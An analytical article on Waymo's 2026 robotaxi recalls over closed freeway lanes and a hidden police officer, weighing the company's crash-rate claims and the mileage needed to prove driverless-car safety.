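In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise that the ramps were closed. Waymo said the software in the Bay Area cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

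The second cause concerns how the planner chooses a path. A closed lane is often empty, so an occupancy grid would correctly mark much of it as free space. If the planner penalizes being close to other traffic heavily and crossing a line of cones only lightly, it can rate the closed lane as the safest place to go. The planner needs to represent that the cones mark a closed lane, as well as where they are.

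Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo in May, told CBS News that the car sped up in a construction zone despite signs and lights, with police in the distance. The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential area.

### Why the fix did not last

The June update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones and give them more weight against other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and allow more remote help. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that the company used simulation and testing during the break. Riders returned to the freeways on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymo are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). According to the recall filing, freeway operations had begun to resume about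 a month earlier.

Closed-lane incidents had resumed by October. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes the three entries as separate occasions. The difference matters because three entries at one closure are weaker evidence of how often the software fails than entries at three different closures.

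The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back. Officers had to use several patrol cars to hold the Waymo back, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he didn't know what a traffic break was when he first met one, but guessed that he should slow down and stay behind.

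Waymo narrowed its freeway operations that day. Three more cars still entered coned-off construction areas on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall filings. The company added more restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its order on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with construction workers and equipment, even after Waymo had taken corrective action. The order has no end date. CBS News reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It extended the pause to its other markets and continued to test on freeways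 with people behind the wheel. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

It is unclear from the recurrences how much the June update helped, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly before and after it. The cars may have handled most closures but failed at variations the update did not cover, since fixing one surprise does not necessarily fix similar ones. Tiền Phong reports that the closures in the October and November incidents involved cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles.

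### An officer hidden from view

The other November recall concerned a crash on 8 May. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the car stopped at a junction when a police officer directing traffic told it to. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

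This is probably the crash described in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a federal report on a Waymo collision in Austin that month. The report lists a speed of 8 mph (13 km/h), property damage and no reported injuries.

In the Austin crash, the car read the officer's signal correctly but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of sight. The software lacked a rule that an instruction stays in force until an officer gives another one or leaves, so a better classifier of hand signals would not have prevented the crash. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Uber's software in Tempe made a related mistake when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

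### Were these failures of perception, and were the scenes rare?

| Case | What the car detected | Where the main error arose |
|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | Sometimes nothing | Perception |
| Towed pickup | The pickup | Prediction |
| School buses | The bus and its stop signals | Prediction, then priorities |
| Flooded road | Water that might be impassable | Planning |
| Phoenix ramp closures | Not the closure | Perception |
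| Bay Area construction zones, May | Unclear | Perception, priorities or both |
| Closed lanes, October and November | Apparently not the closure | Probably perception |
| Hidden police officer | The signal to stop | Memory of the signal |

The classification relies mostly on Waymo's own brief explanations, and an outside investigation might assign some causes differently. Perception clearly matters, but detectors of unfamiliar objects would have done little to prevent several of these failures, because they involved familiar things such as school buses, police officers and cones.

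Ed Olson, the chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that general vision software does "a pretty good job" with strange objects, such as a disco ball carried down the street. He finds it harder to handle situations that require reasoning about human behaviour. He also argues against trying to collect every edge case, because the tail is so long that new situations keep appearing. His company has a commercial interest in that view, but most of Waymo's recalls fit his distinction between strange objects and human behaviour.

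Baron reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called a September 2025 school-bus incident an "edge case". Tech Brew disagrees with that kind of description because school buses are relatively common. TNW makes the same point about construction, which it calls a daily feature of American freeways. Both are right about how often drivers meet these scenes. By Koopman's later definition, a common scene can still be an edge case if the training data under-represents it, but that would be a fault in the data or the testing, and the existence of many rare scenes would be a poor excuse for it.

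Floods and traffic breaks are rarer on any one street, but in a fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week, an event that affects one trip in 100,000 happens about five times a week.

### What the crash rates show

Waymo also has evidence that its cars are much safer overall than human drivers. It claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

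Reports earlier in 2026 gave a 13-fold reduction in Waymo crashes, but for different categories. TNW gave it for crashes with serious injuries or worse, and the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* gave it for crashes with pedestrians. Both could be correct, since Engadget reported in June that Waymo claimed 92% reductions in both categories, which is about a factor of 13.

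Peer-reviewed comparisons by Waymo's researchers also favour the company's cars, but outside analyses are more independent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than human drivers', according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but its crash rate per million miles is falling.

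Any such percentage depends on the human baseline. The Insurance Institute's researchers warned that differences in reporting rules and standards make the comparison difficult. A robotaxi company may have to report a scrape that two human drivers would settle privately. Counting only police-reported human crashes is therefore unfair to the robotaxi, but if researchers add an estimate for unreported crashes, the result depends on that estimate. This problem affects serious crashes less, but there are fewer of them, so chance has more influence on the rate.

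A fleet that mostly drives on city streets should also be compared with people driving on similar streets, at similar times and in similar weather. When a company withdraws its cars from flooded areas or freeways, its average may improve because the remaining driving is easier, so the human baseline should exclude those conditions too. A human average that includes drunk drivers and old cars is also easier to beat than one limited to sober drivers in new cars with automatic emergency braking.

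These objections could considerably change the size of the advantage, but they seem less likely to remove it, since an outside group found a gap as large as 76% in Phoenix crashes. That result may not hold on every type of road.

There is much less evidence for Waymo's competitors. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, the Los Angeles Times reports. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox both claim to be safer than human drivers but have yet to match Waymo's scale. A small fleet may have few recorded failures because it has driven few miles, so a shorter list of recalls isn't evidence of better software.

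### How a safer fleet can fail where people rarely do

Human drivers crash because they get tired, drink, speed or look at their phones. An automated driving system does none of these things, so it can avoid many crashes on ordinary roads. But people usually understand a police roadblock or a row of cones even if they have never seen that exact arrangement. The invented figures below show how both facts can affect an average.

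| Type of driving | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Fleet crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.99% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.01% | 10 | 500 |
| All | 100% | 3.0 | 0.55 |

The fleet crashes 82% less often than people overall, although it is 50 times as likely as a person to crash in unfamiliar scenes. If the company expands to roads where unfamiliar scenes make up 1% of the miles, the human crash rate barely changes, at 3.1, but the fleet's rises to 5.5. The fleet is then more dangerous than human drivers, even though its software hasn't changed.

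Crash rates also leave out failures that happen to end harmlessly. None of the 11 entries into closed lanes in October and November caused a collision, so none raised Waymo's crash rate. At half a million trips a week, that is about one entry per 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, since many trips don't use a freeway.

It is harder to say whether such entries are very dangerous. Hogan thinks the I-280 incident would probably not have ended too badly, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding collisions. But road workers rely on the closure to protect them and may not be watching for a car coming through it at speed. A low crash rate for passengers and other drivers is weak evidence that these workers are safe.

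If one human driver misreads a road closure, the next may not, but cars with the same software can repeat the same mistake, as seven of Waymo's did on 18 May. This makes a bad release more dangerous, although one good update can correct the whole fleet within days.

### How many miles would prove it?

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They used the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. As with other validation targets, the number of event-free miles needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the rate:

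n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the human rate. If there were one death, it would have to drive about 435 million miles.

TNW put Waymo's total at more than 170 million miles in June 2026, and the company later reported more than 200 million. Even if there had been no deaths in those 200 million miles, they would show only that the death rate was below about 1.5 per 100 million miles. The total is still too small for proof, but it is now fairly close.

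Demonstrating a modest improvement takes much more driving. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 0.87 per 100 million miles, 20% below the human rate. The fleet would typically have to drive about 5 billion miles to show the difference at 95% confidence. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so showing a reduction in injury crashes takes much less driving. Waymo's mileage can support a claim of a large reduction in injury crashes if the baseline is sound.

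All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. If each of Waymo's half a million weekly trips covered 8 miles, the fleet would drive 4 million miles a week with passengers and need about 69 weeks to reach 275 million. But the school-bus filing describes two driverless software releases only 11 weeks apart. The August release introduced a fault that miles driven on the earlier software could not have revealed.

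Most of the system carries over from one update to the next, so discarding all the old miles each time would be too strict. But the mileage alone doesn't show how much of the old evidence still applies. A change to the operational design domain raises the same question. Years of driving on city streets may show that a car detects pedestrians well, but they provide little evidence about how it handles freeway lane closures.

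For a known weakness, counting encounters is more practical than counting miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. Waymo could collect these with people behind the wheel, and because roadworks are common, this would be far quicker than waiting for data on deaths. The encounters would have to cover different layouts, lighting and types of closure, because 3,000 passes by the same row of cones would mostly test the same scene.
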